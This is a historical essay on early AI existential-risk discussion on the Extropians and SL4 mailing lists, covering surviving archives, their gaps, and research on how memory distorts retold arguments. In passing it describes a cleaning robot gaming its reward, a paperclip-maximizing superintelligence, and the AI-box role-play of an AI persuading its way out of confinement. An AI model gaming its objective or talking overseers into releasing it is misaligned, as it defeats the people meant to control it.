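# How early AI risk arguments were first stated on mailing lists, and how they were later remembered

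## The mailing lists, their members and the usual origin story

People argued about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on internet mailing lists years before institutes, bestselling books and governments took up the subject. The two most important lists were the Extropians list, which began about 1991, and SL4, which began in 2000. Most of their members were transhumanists, who hoped technology would free people from limits such as ageing, death and the capacity of the human brain. Many expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and some came to think such machines might kill everyone. Researchers now call the work of preventing this "AI existential safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines it as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to or greater than human extinction in moral significance.

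Few people today have read the lists. Most know the early arguments from later books, essays, interviews and recollections, many by people who took part. These accounts sometimes differ from the surviving messages, and from each other, on who first made an argument and what it was supposed to prove.

### How a mailing list worked

A mailing list was an email address with software that sent a copy of each subscriber's message to all the others. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996), who managed the Extropians list, reposted the instructions he sent to new subscribers. The software altered each message so that an ordinary reply went to the whole list. To answer one person, a subscriber had to type that person's address.

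A reply kept the subject line of the earlier message, with "Re:" in front, and the messages under one subject line made up a thread. Writers showed what they were answering by copying some of the earlier text and putting a ">" at the start of each copied line. Two ">" signs marked a quotation inside a quotation. McFadzean's message opens by quoting a few lines from a subscriber called Hara Ra, who had lost the instructions in a computer crash. Some writers did not trim the earlier message. Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, answered a three-week-old message on SL4 with a few paragraphs and left the whole of the old message underneath, a long newspaper report on the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that new technologies could bring about something like human extinction.

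Quoting of this kind can preserve a line from a message that has since disappeared, but it can also leave out the reasons its author gave. McFadzean told subscribers that a couple of quoted lines were usually enough.

The archives present the messages as web pages that a reader can sort by author, date, subject or thread. Some of the dates are wrong. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were set incorrectly.

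### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropians email list grew out of a network of readers of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More and Tom Bell, who used the pen name T. O. Morrow, produced 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a loose measure of intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the list's members and disliked their politics, thought the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government.

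More (1996) told a subscriber in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there is no archive for the first five years. The public record starts in July 1996, when More (1996) announced in *The Extropian Principles* that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were appearing in an archive. The record from then on is large. In *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the developer of a browsing tool counted about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or some 45 a day. Traffic in the earlier years could be far lower. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on figures for one quiet week with 24 messages from 21 people.

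McFadzean's instructions listed AI as one of about a dozen interests, along with life extension, nanotechnology, space colonization and the economics of the future. They also ruled out "debating the basics". A newcomer who wanted to argue that death was desirable, or that governments were good for people, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. Hal Finney, a member whose advice McFadzean included, told newcomers to begin with the books, including Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. People who have all read the same books leave much unsaid, so someone reading a message decades later may have to reconstruct premises that its author saw no need to state.

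By 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 19, wanted a narrower mailing list than the Extropians'. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the Extropians as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but relayed recurring complaints that their list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human minds appear and the future becomes hard to predict. He approved each member himself and sent questions of philosophy, ethics and morality back to the Extropians.

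SL4 followed within a year. The letters stand for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what a person could take in stride; somebody at level 2 could think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". SL4 was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. In 2004, the people who ran SL4's chat room advertised it as sometimes friendly to beginners, unlike the mailing list, and noted that many of its users also frequented the Extropians' chat room.

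Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reports that the Extropians list ran into technical trouble and that its members rebuilt it on a new platform as extropy-chat, whose official archive starts in October 2003. Adrian Tymes, who posted to both, regards extropy-chat as the same list continued and says most regular posters moved across. The two archives together hold about 256,000 messages. The list continued after its sponsor, the Extropy Institute, closed. Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, reported that the board had voted to close the institute, its mission "essentially completed".

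By then the discussion was about to move to blogs. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog on human rationality with its own discussion threads. Wei Dai, who ran a separate mailing list on philosophy and physics, told its members in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he was spending most of his online discussion time at LessWrong. In 2011 a subscriber who proposed closing SL4 estimated that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active.

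### The people

Eight members of this small world recur in the cases.

- Max More, a British-born philosopher, led the Extropy Institute and wrote its statement of principles. Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*, reports that More now doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence.
- Hal Finney (died 2014) was a programmer who helped to develop the encryption program PGP and received the first Bitcoin transaction.
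- Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, joined the Extropians list when it began. He expects AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky does.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined in 1995, became founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, wrote to the Extropians list as a teenager. He founded SL4 and, in 2000, the Singularity Institute, a non-profit research organization.
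- Dan Clemmensen posted to the Extropians list in 1996, when members were arguing over what a superintelligence would do to humanity.
- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* and disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to make such machines safe.
- Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed an early form of digital money called b-money. He also hosts copies of the Extropians and SL4 archives.

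### Some terms

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. List members often wrote "SI", or "Power".

They also wrote about a machine's goals, for which more technical writers use the term "utility function". A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the machine prefers. Suppose a chess program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A risky move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the program prefers it to a certain draw. For each possible action, the machine multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the largest total. The numbers need not match what the machine's makers wanted.

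People have long disputed whether real machines would work like this. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one programmer objected that no real system can evaluate every possible action, so it relies on shortcuts that shape its behaviour as much as any utility function. His opponent replied that a maximizer with limited computing power would take such shortcuts. People who argue about an imagined superintelligence with a single fixed goal usually assume something close to the second view.

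Outer alignment means giving an AI the right goal, and inner alignment means getting the AI to acquire the goal it was trained towards. A cleaning robot that earns points for each gram of dirt it collects may tip the dirt out and collect it again. This is an outer failure, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. If they had correctly rewarded clean floors, but all the dirt in training was dark, the robot might learn to get rid of dark patches and later tear up a black rug, which is an inner failure. Researchers coined both terms around 2019, so describing a message from 2001 as a warning about inner alignment restates it in later terms that may be more precise than the original.

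### The story as Luke Muehlhauser told it

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2011, told the usual story in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Humanity's Efforts So Far*. He began with the writer Samuel Butler in 1863, then moved through Alan Turing to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser credited Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, with popularizing Good's idea in 1993 and probably doing more than anyone else to start discussion of AI risk online. Muehlhauser wrote that members of the Extropians list and SL4 discussed several proposals long before academic papers made them prominent. One was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be benevolent and to remain so.

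Yudkowsky is the most prominent figure in what follows. As a boy he read a book by Vinge and, by his own account, knew on page 47 how he would spend his life. At 17 he wrote "Staring into the Singularity". In 1998 Hanson invited him and 33 others to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay. Thirteen responded, Vinge answered them, and the discussion continued on the Extropians list, from which Hanson later published 15 selected posts. Yudkowsky thought that More had underestimated how different from humans an AI would probably be, and his disagreement grew into "Coding a Transhuman AI". In May 2000 he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organization for AI safety. He founded the Singularity Institute that July and published "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to make the movement more respectable to academics, and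 pursued the movement's questions at Oxford.

Muehlhauser admitted that he had left out many people and events, and that he gave Yudkowsky more space because the two worked together. Some readers still objected to the tone. One laughed out loud at a section headed with Yudkowsky's name and thought it was too early to rank him among history's great figures. Another said the post read like a high-school textbook, presenting living colleagues as if they were figures from hundreds of years ago, and expected outsiders to find it baffling. A third wanted more credit for Vinge, whose 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* already had a superintelligence threatening a galactic civilization.

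Muehlhauser seems to have revised the post in response. Readers quoted an earlier version that called the young Yudkowsky "an exceptionally bright kid" and said that LessWrong's discussions had led to some of "the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere in the world". The later version calls him "a bright kid" and describes the work as among the "most interesting". Even a written retelling can change within weeks or months of publication, and two people who cite it may have read different versions.

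### Five claims to check

An origin story can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Each of the six cases is therefore checked on five separate claims:

1. who made the argument;
2. when they made it;
3. what premises it rested on;
4. what conclusion they drew;
5. why people changed their minds.

Even colleagues can easily credit the wrong people. A post by Muehlhauser implied that one of Yudkowsky's papers on decision theory presented results from the LessWrong discussions. A reader pointed out that the results were Yudkowsky's own, and the later version of the post corrects this.

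Sources also disagree about when the Extropy Institute was founded. Vita-More, writing as its president, said that More and Bell formed it in 1990. Muehlhauser gave 1991. Giulio Prisco, a list member since the 1990s, put its founding in the 1980s in the article that Turing Church reprinted, perhaps because he had the magazine in mind. Documents from the time can contain errors too. Yudkowsky announced that his Singularitarian list would open on April 11th, 1999, but the charter in the same message gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", although March 11th was a Thursday that year.

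Premises and conclusions are harder to check, since a later writer can keep an argument's wording but change its purpose. Accounts of the Singularity Institute's founding, for example, differ on what the institute was for. Muehlhauser writes that the founders discussed an organization "specializing in AI safety". Goertzel, writing two months after the institute opened, described it as devoted to "seed AI", meaning a simple program that rewrites its own code to become more and more intelligent. Goertzel was an outsider summarizing a movement for general readers, and he may have missed an existing concern with safety. But his description fits Yudkowsky's announcement from the previous year, which gave the Singularitarians' aim as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible".

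If the aim did change, somebody changed his mind, but Muehlhauser's history includes no change of mind. In it, Yudkowsky reads Vinge, finds his vocation and goes to work on the problem. Old messages are also weakest as evidence of why someone changed his mind. They can show that a person held one view in 1999 and another in 2001, but the explanation usually comes from that person, often years afterwards.

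## What survives of the archives and what is missing

Nobody can check who first made an argument if the relevant messages are missing. Messages from the first five years of the Extropians list were private and seem never to have been made public. The later messages survive in several copies, each with its own faults.

### The private period

On 1 August 1996, a week after the list's public archive opened, the subscriber Eugene Leitl asked whether the old list was archived on the web too. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, answered the next morning that he was pretty sure there would never be a public archive of it. Subscribers to the old list had needed an author's permission to forward a message to anyone else, so whoever put the old messages on the web would have to ask "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking. Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list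 was "essentially lost".

Freeman had once asked why the list worked this way, but someone who knew refused to tell him. He could see two advantages. Members could speak with some confidence that their employers would not find out what they said, and some thought they could send copyrighted material to a private list because that did not count as publishing. He doubted that either was the real reason. The person who refused had mentioned the American Information Exchange (AMIX), a defunct online marketplace, so Freeman guessed that the list had once been open and that someone had tried to sell its archives there.

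On 3 August, More replied that there was no secret. He confirmed that worry about employers had played a part, and agreed with Freeman that an anonymous remailer, a service that hides an email's sender, now gave better protection. He did not think copyright had been a reason, though the idea sounded to him like Perry Metzger, who had started the list and very soon handed it over. He recalled nothing like the AMIX story and thought the list had always been private. He also asked others who had helped set the policy to send in their recollections.

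When the list was about five years old, a subscriber already had a theory about its early days that More, its leader, did not recognize. The subscriber's AMIX theory is probably wrong, since More was in a much better position to know, though More was also writing from memory.

That same evening More told Leitl that no archive of the first five years existed, and suggested that people add their own best posts to the new one, as long as they quoted only people who had consented. Eight days later More wrote that he had "almost all the postings" from those years, mostly on floppy disks, and would soon copy them to a larger Zip disk. When he told Leitl that no archive existed, he presumably meant a web-based one, since that was what Leitl had asked about.

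Meanwhile, Robin Hanson had proposed a way to publish the old messages. One volunteer would collect everybody's private files and their permission to publish. A program would then delete all messages and quotations from people who had not given permission. Hanson had "many megs" of old messages himself, and a member called Hal, presumably Hal Finney, had some too. Max More supported the plan and wanted extra helpers to track down former members. If a really good post quoted someone they could not trace, he was willing to cut the quotation, even if this left the post "slightly puzzling".

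On 23 August Leitl complained that the list's policy was keeping members from excellent technical material. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, asked who had volunteered to carry out the plan and said that anyone who wanted to start could use his copies, but there is no sign that anyone did.

By 1999 newer members did not know that the list had once been private. Yudkowsky had the impression that it began in 1996. Harvey Newstrom corrected him, explaining that the list had once been for paying members only, who could not copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky answered largely in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and calling the messages source material for "the SCHOOLBOOKS of the future". About seventeen hours later More told him to relax. More said he had practically everything since the list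 began "in 1991 or 1992", and believed that at least a couple of other people did as well.

In a message from June 2000, a writer whose name is missing from the surviving copy recalled a stricter rule, under which members had agreed not to store one another's messages without permission. The writer guessed that some had broken the agreement. Freeman, writing within weeks of the change, mentioned only forwarding. His version fits better with the behaviour of More, Hanson and Hal, who openly discussed on the list the files they had kept.

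No release of these files is known. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* reports that no complete archive exists. Old mail sometimes reappears, though. The Linux programmer Alan Cox recovered messages from 1993 to 1995 from an old disk that nobody had happened to reuse, and a colleague who signed himself Ted (2000) replied that he had others going back to 1991. More's disks may still be readable, but getting permission to release their contents has become harder with time because some contributors, including Finney, can no longer give it.

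Some later discussion may be missing for the same reason. *META* (More, 1998) announced that the list would split into one open to anyone and another, Extropians-Select, for Extropy Institute members who wanted to discuss ideas in depth. If the second list went ahead as planned, the more careful version of an argument may have been posted there and never reached the public archive.

### The public archive and its copies

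David McFadzean kept the public archive on a server called lucifer.com, where a program named Hypermail turned each message into a web page. In 2002 McFadzean also loaded every message since July 1996 into a forum on the Extropy Institute's website and created an account there for everyone who had ever posted. *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) described that site as very slow and broken.

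The lucifer.com archive was public, but search engines did not show it because the site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages search engines should not crawl, excluded it. In 2012 Wei Dai noticed that none of the posts appeared in Google. He put a copy on his own site and submitted it for indexing.

Dai was working from files that Luke Muehlhauser had downloaded. Muehlhauser believed that everything before 1998 was private, and Dai, who found posts from 1996 and 1997 among the files, asked why. More's messages from the time show that the public period began in July 1996, so Muehlhauser's date was about a year and a half too late. A researcher who relied on it would skip the 1996 argument over what a superintelligence would do to humanity.

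Another set of copies is on diyhpl.us. Hypermail generated many of its pages on 1 November 2002 and others on 15 January 2003.

The SL4 archive reportedly holds 21,302 messages, about a sixth as many as the old Extropians archive. In November 2002 Yudkowsky advertised SL4's monthly live chat to the Extropians. Anything people said in the chat would be missing from the SL4 archive unless someone later repeated it by email.

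The newest way to search the Extropians archive is a website that appeared in March 2026 and now covers extropy-chat too. Users can follow a thread, list everything by one author or browse a map that places similar messages close together. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* explains that the site runs on a small server and has no semantic search, which would find messages by meaning. The developer has grouped the messages into labelled clusters, which helps, but someone looking for an early form of an argument may still have to guess the words its author used.

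Subject lines don't help much either. More's appeal for a volunteer archivist was in a thread that had been called "transhuman sex", and Yudkowsky's outburst about the lost messages is under "Nextropians".

### The gap in 2003

The extropy-chat archive starts in October 2003, some time after the old archive stops. Adrian Tymes put the gap at about a year and a half, counting from the end of Dai's copy. That would mean the old archive ends in spring 2002.

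This overstates the gap, at least for the diyhpl.us copy, which includes a message that Yudkowsky sent on 7 November 2002. Measured from that date, the gap is less than a year. It may be shorter still, because Dai described the files that Muehlhauser had downloaded as running from 1998 to 2003. The length depends on the date of the last message in the fullest copy, which nobody seems to have published. For now, a failed search for a message from 2003 should count for less than a failed search for one from 2000.

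### Damaged messages

The archived copy of the June 2000 message about the old storage rule is incomplete. It has a date and the subject line "PR disasters" but no sender, and one sentence stops after "a fully free intellectual". The writer had been on the list in its early days and belonged to another list that banned archives, but these details are not enough to identify them.

In two of More's messages from 1996, the sender line also breaks off just after the bracket where his email address should be. If a program removed the addresses, it may also have removed the whole sender line from messages sent without a name, but this is a guess. The usual way to identify a missing sender is to find a reply that begins by naming the person it quotes. Nobody has yet found one for "PR disasters", so its author remains unknown.

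Replies can also restore missing text. In *'exi-liberty' list created*, Whitaker (2001) invited libertarians to join a new mailing list. One copy breaks off after "James", partway through a name, and lacks the list's address. The next day, More quoted the passage in a reply objecting to the list's name, and that reply includes the full name, James Rogers, and the address.

But quotations can also mislead. When More answered Freeman in August 1996, he quoted Freeman's statement that anything of value was essentially lost but cut the explanation just before it, about needing everyone's permission. If Freeman's message had disappeared, a reader would know that he thought the old list was lost but not why.

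More's 1999 reply to Yudkowsky appears twice on diyhpl.us under different page numbers, apparently because someone generated the archive more than once. If an old essay links to a message by its page number, the link may now lead to a different message or to nothing. Citing the sender, date and subject line together is safer.

Apart from the wrongly set clocks, time zones can make one message look like two. The archive lists Freeman's message at 6:36 a.m., while More's reply gives its time as 5:36, which is the same moment in the next time zone west.

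Most of the links inside the messages no longer work. The 2026 website gives each one a button that looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. When a message is mainly a link and a comment on it, a reader without the linked page may not be able to tell which argument the writer was accepting or rejecting.

### Other records of the early years

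The best public substitute for the private messages is the magazine *Extropy*. By 2017 Deku-shrub had collected most of the issues published between 1988 and 1996. A reader called Phil Goetz then offered scans of seven more, which he thought would leave only issue 2 missing. Months later, another reader noticed that the scans had not appeared, wrote to Goetz and got no reply, so they may exist only on Goetz's computer.

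Neural's *Extropy n.2* is volume 4, number 2, from 1993, not the missing issue. Its 47 pages include Hans Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace", an article by Finney on electronic cash and one by More on transforming oneself through technology. A magazine like this can show that an idea was in print by a certain date. It is less useful for finding out who objected to the idea, or whether its author borrowed it from a discussion on the list, because it contains finished articles and not the arguments behind them.

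Some traces of the private list survive on other lists. The 1994 statistics are available only because Wilson sent them to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. The permission rule forbade forwarding people's messages freely, so substantial arguments probably got out less often than automatic statistics like these.

The *Cypherpunks Mailing List Archive* on cryptoanarchy.wiki warns that its 1992 messages contain an unrecognized time zone, and that its compiler could not identify the posts to which some messages reply.

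Researchers can sometimes recover an entire mailing list from the Wayback Machine. In *Nupedia-l Archives*, Reagle recovered the mailing list of Nupedia, the encyclopedia project that came before Wikipedia, from pages the Internet Archive had saved in August 2003. The same method might fill some of the 2003 gap in the Extropians archive, but it cannot recover messages from the private period, because they were never on the web.

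### What a failed search can show

Someone may claim that an argument appeared on the Extropians list before its earliest known statement. If a search for the earlier message finds nothing, the message may never have existed, it may have been lost, or it may be in the archive in words the searcher did not try.

Let *c* be the share of messages that survive, and *r* the chance that a search finds a surviving message. If the earlier message existed, the search finds it with probability *c* × *r* and misses it with probability 1 − *c* × *r*. If the message never existed, the search always finds nothing.

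If *c* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.9 (illustrative figures, not measurements), the search misses an existing message with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Across 200 claims of this kind, half of them true, it would find nothing for about 37 of the 100 true claims and for all 100 false ones. So after an empty search, someone who began with even odds should still think there is about a 27% chance (37 out of 137) that the earlier message existed.

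The general rule is that a failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − *c* × *r*. The result depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Situation | *c* | *r* | Odds before the search | Chance the message existed, after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.7 | 0.9 | Even | 27% |
| A perfect search | 0.7 | 1 | Even | 23% |
| The searcher does not know the author's wording | 0.7 | 0.5 | Even | 39% |
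| A period with few losses | 0.95 | 0.9 | Even | 13% |
| The private period | 0.02 | 0.9 | Even | Just under 50% |
| A reliable witness remembers the message | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3 to 1 in favour | 53% |

A failed search for a message from the private period is almost no evidence that nobody wrote it, because the search would be nearly as likely to fail if someone had. Better software can't do much about missing messages. If the odds that a message was written were even before the search, and the archive has lost 30% of its contents, then even a perfect search that finds nothing leaves a 23% chance that the message was written.

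People often repeat their arguments, which should make them easier to find, but repetition helps less here because these archives tend to lose messages in blocks, such as the first five years or several months around 2003. If someone made an argument in three messages, and a search had a separate 37% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three only 5% of the time. Finding nothing would then leave roughly a 5% chance that the messages existed. If the three messages either all survived or all disappeared, the search would miss all three about 30% of the time, and finding nothing would leave a 23% chance that they existed. The second calculation is closer to what happened to the Extropians list.

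Gaps in the archives affect some of the disputes about who was first. People have looked for early mentions of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Finding none in the well-preserved years is decent evidence that nobody on the list had written about it by then, but finding none in years whose archives are private is little evidence of that. The archives also lack transcripts of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which one person played an AI trying to talk another into letting it out, because the participants never published them.

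Finding a message proves that somebody had made the argument by its date, but someone else may have made it earlier, in a message that is now on one of More's floppy disks.

### Mailing lists as historical sources

Historians have only recently begun to use mailing lists in this way. *Only the Initiates Will Have the Secrets Revealed* (Hocquet and Wieber, 2017) studies the Computational Chemistry List, which started in January 1991, at about the same time as the Extropians list. Hocquet and Wieber analysed two long quarrels about scientific software, including who should own it and whether other chemists could reproduce its results. They chose a mailing list because people write informally there and reveal disagreements they would leave out of published papers.

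For the Extropians, too, we learn more about what survived from Max More's offhand remark about his floppy disks than we probably would from a formal history of the Extropy Institute.

Informal writing has drawbacks as evidence, though. Wieber, Pisanty and Hocquet (2018), in *We were here before the Web and hype…*, regard the language of internet forums as neither written nor oral and call it "quasi-orality". Members of the Extropians list joked, exaggerated and tried out ideas. When Yudkowsky told the list in 1999 that he would have to shoot them for losing the archive, he was obviously joking. It is harder to tell whether a prediction about machines killing everyone was serious, particularly for a reader who does not know the writer.

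Wieber and his colleagues recommend preserving the time, subject line and other technical details of each message along with its text. For example, the text of "PR disasters" is nearly complete, but without a sender, nobody can use it to trace who believed what. They also consider heated arguments especially valuable, because people in a quarrel spell out what they think is at stake. But historians who read only the quarrels may miss ideas that nobody disputed at the time.

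### Privacy and consent

The old permission rule made the list's history harder to write, but members had reasons for wanting it. "PR disasters" said that people would censor themselves if they expected their words to cause them trouble later. It called the private years "heady and exciting" and expressed regret that no publishable record existed, but still suggested starting another list with a no-archive rule. It also proposed replacing each sender's name with a pseudonym that a program would calculate from the sender's email address and a secret phrase. Regular readers would get to know the pseudonyms, but outsiders could not easily link them to real people.

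In January 2023 Nick Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the Extropians archive for embarrassing material. He reproduced the worst of his own messages in *Apology for an Old Email* before anyone else could. It was a 1996 email on race and intelligence that used a racial slur. He repudiated it completely, called it disgusting and said that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. The apology spread quickly after his colleague Anders Sandberg shared it on Twitter two days later. Some readers found the subject painful. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* describes it as so stressful that its author did not plan to join any long debate in the comments. Oxford University investigated, and in August it concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

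Bostrom also wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten", since people had developed the good ideas elsewhere and written them up more readably. A reader who wants to understand the case for worrying about superintelligence will indeed learn more from *Superintelligence* than from his emails of the 1990s. But a finished book seldom shows who first suggested an idea, who objected to it or what the author used to think. Later accounts disagree on these points, and without the archive we would have only the participants' word for them.

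Historians have discussed how to use such material responsibly. In 2016 Alexandre Hocquet asked an email list of historians of computing whether he should name the chemists he was quoting. Their messages were public, and they had accepted a disclaimer when they posted, but he was not sure that this was enough. He did not want to hide their identities completely, because a chemist's job or stake in a software company helped to explain the arguments. Kevin Driscoll replied that researchers still had a duty to the people concerned even when messages were public. He suggested paraphrasing, so that a malicious reader could not find the original by searching for a phrase. Douglas (2016), a curator at the MIT Museum, noted that the law differs between countries. She added that many writers tell people before quoting them, so that anyone with concerns can respond.

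Paraphrase works less well when the dispute is about the exact words. Whether a message from 2001 warned of one danger or another can depend on a single phrase, and a reader who has only the paraphrase must trust whoever paraphrased it. In such cases it seems reasonable to quote and name people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who later published on the same questions under their own names. Someone who posted a few times in 1997 and never wrote about AI again has a stronger claim to be left alone, and a historian can usually describe their argument without naming them.

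## What research on memory says about retold arguments

When an old message is missing, the best evidence of its contents is usually someone's memory of it. Even when the message survives, most people know the argument only from a later account. Psychologists, sociologists and historians who study such accounts keep finding the same few kinds of error.

### Remembering one's own old opinions

In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on whether people notice when they change their minds. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* says they asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether busing children to different schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included someone secretly working for the experimenters, who had come with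 strong arguments against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers as accurately as they could. Students who had opposed busing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, and students who had supported it thought they had been against it. A comparison group that had not heard the arguments remembered its answers fairly well.

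The political scientist Gregory Markus found much the same over nine years. His 1986 paper used a survey of American parents and their grown-up children, who had given their opinions on political issues in 1973. In 1982 interviewers asked them for their current opinions and for the answers they thought they had given in 1973. On individual issues, people's memories of their 1973 answers matched their 1982 opinions better than they matched what they had actually said in 1973.

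Part of this may be innocent, because some people had no settled view to remember. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) point to earlier work by Philip Converse, who found that some people's answers to certain survey questions varied almost at random over time. Such people can sensibly guess that they thought in 1973 what they think now. This explanation is weaker for people who wrote hundreds of messages on one subject.

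In 2018, Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported a newer version of the experiment, in which participants read a one-sided text on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Those whose beliefs shifted tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students on a course that was meant to improve their study skills but didn't. Afterwards the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students still on the waiting list showed no such bias. Ross later argued that people work out their past from their present and from a theory of how they have changed. They exaggerate the similarity if they believe they have been consistent, and the difference if they believe something transformed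 them. Someone telling a conversion story may therefore make their old views sound more mistaken than they were.

### Memory checked against a record

Old conversations are harder to check than old questionnaires, because few people record them. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, studied a case in which recordings existed. Dean was a lawyer to President Richard Nixon during the Watergate scandal, when the White House tried to hide its part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, so he used newspaper clippings to try to remember what he had been doing at each point. The committee then discovered that Nixon had secretly taped everything said in his office. Neisser compared Dean's account of two meetings with the transcripts.

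Dean's account of the start of the first meeting, on 15 September 1972, was almost entirely wrong. He testified that Nixon had praised him straight away and that he had warned Nixon the cover-up might unravel. According to the transcript, Nixon did not praise him at the start, and Dean told Nixon later in the meeting that nothing would come "crashing down". Neisser thought Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone.

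Dean was much more accurate about the first hour of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, when he delivered a report he had prepared in advance. He had planned to tell Nixon that there was a cancer on the presidency, used the image more than once that morning, and repeated it to the Senate about three months later. By then he had added a warning that the cancer would kill the president, which is not in the transcript. Nixon did say several times that a million dollars to pay the burglars would be no problem, but Dean remembered him saying it at a meeting eight days earlier.

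Ulric Neisser compared John Dean's Watergate testimony with recordings of the conversations Dean described. Dean was often wrong about who said what on a particular day, though he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Neisser used the term "repisodic" for memories that feel like memories of one event but combine many similar ones. Similarly, a former member of the Extropians list could be right that people discussed an argument there in the 1990s and wrong about who started the discussion.

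Questioning did not reliably expose Dean's mistakes. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for exact words, Dean became more specific and insisted he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript. An interviewer who presses someone for a quotation from 1996 could get an invented one in the same way.

Dean was one ambitious man with a great deal at stake, and Neisser guessed that he distorted more than most people would. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) studied ordinary people in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they asked people in several American cities about that day, including how they had heard the news, where they were and what they were doing. They asked again about one, three and ten years later, and 202 people answered all four times.

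After a year, 63% of people's answers agreed with their first ones. The figure fell seven more percentage points by the third year and then stayed about the same. Their confidence averaged more than 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 throughout, and after ten years it had almost no correlation with their consistency (0.07).

Most of the errors appeared early, and people then repeated them. One participant first wrote that they had been making breakfast in the kitchen. A year later they remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in both later surveys they remembered ironing there. Newspapers could not correct this error because they did not report where the participant had been.

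Errors about public facts were sometimes corrected. The share of people who correctly recalled where President Bush was during the 9/11 attacks fell from 90% to 60% in the first year, but it rose to 85% after Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed him in a classroom. Similarly, someone who misremembers when Bostrom published a paper will probably be corrected, since anyone can look up the date, but they may spend decades repeating a mistake about which conversation gave them an idea.

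Hirst and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, because they had no recording of what each person did on the morning of 9/11. The 202 people were also only a tenth of those who answered the first survey. Researchers disagree about how such memories change over time. Heike Schmolck, Elizabeth Buffalo and Larry Squire asked people how they heard the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, and found little distortion after 15 months but much more after 32. Hirst and colleagues found no such delayed decline, even after ten years.

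### Passing an argument along

A reader of a recent book on AI risk may be several retellings away from the original message. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, studied such chains in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. His best-known story, a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts", became shorter, and the parts that English readers found strange dropped out or turned into something more familiar.

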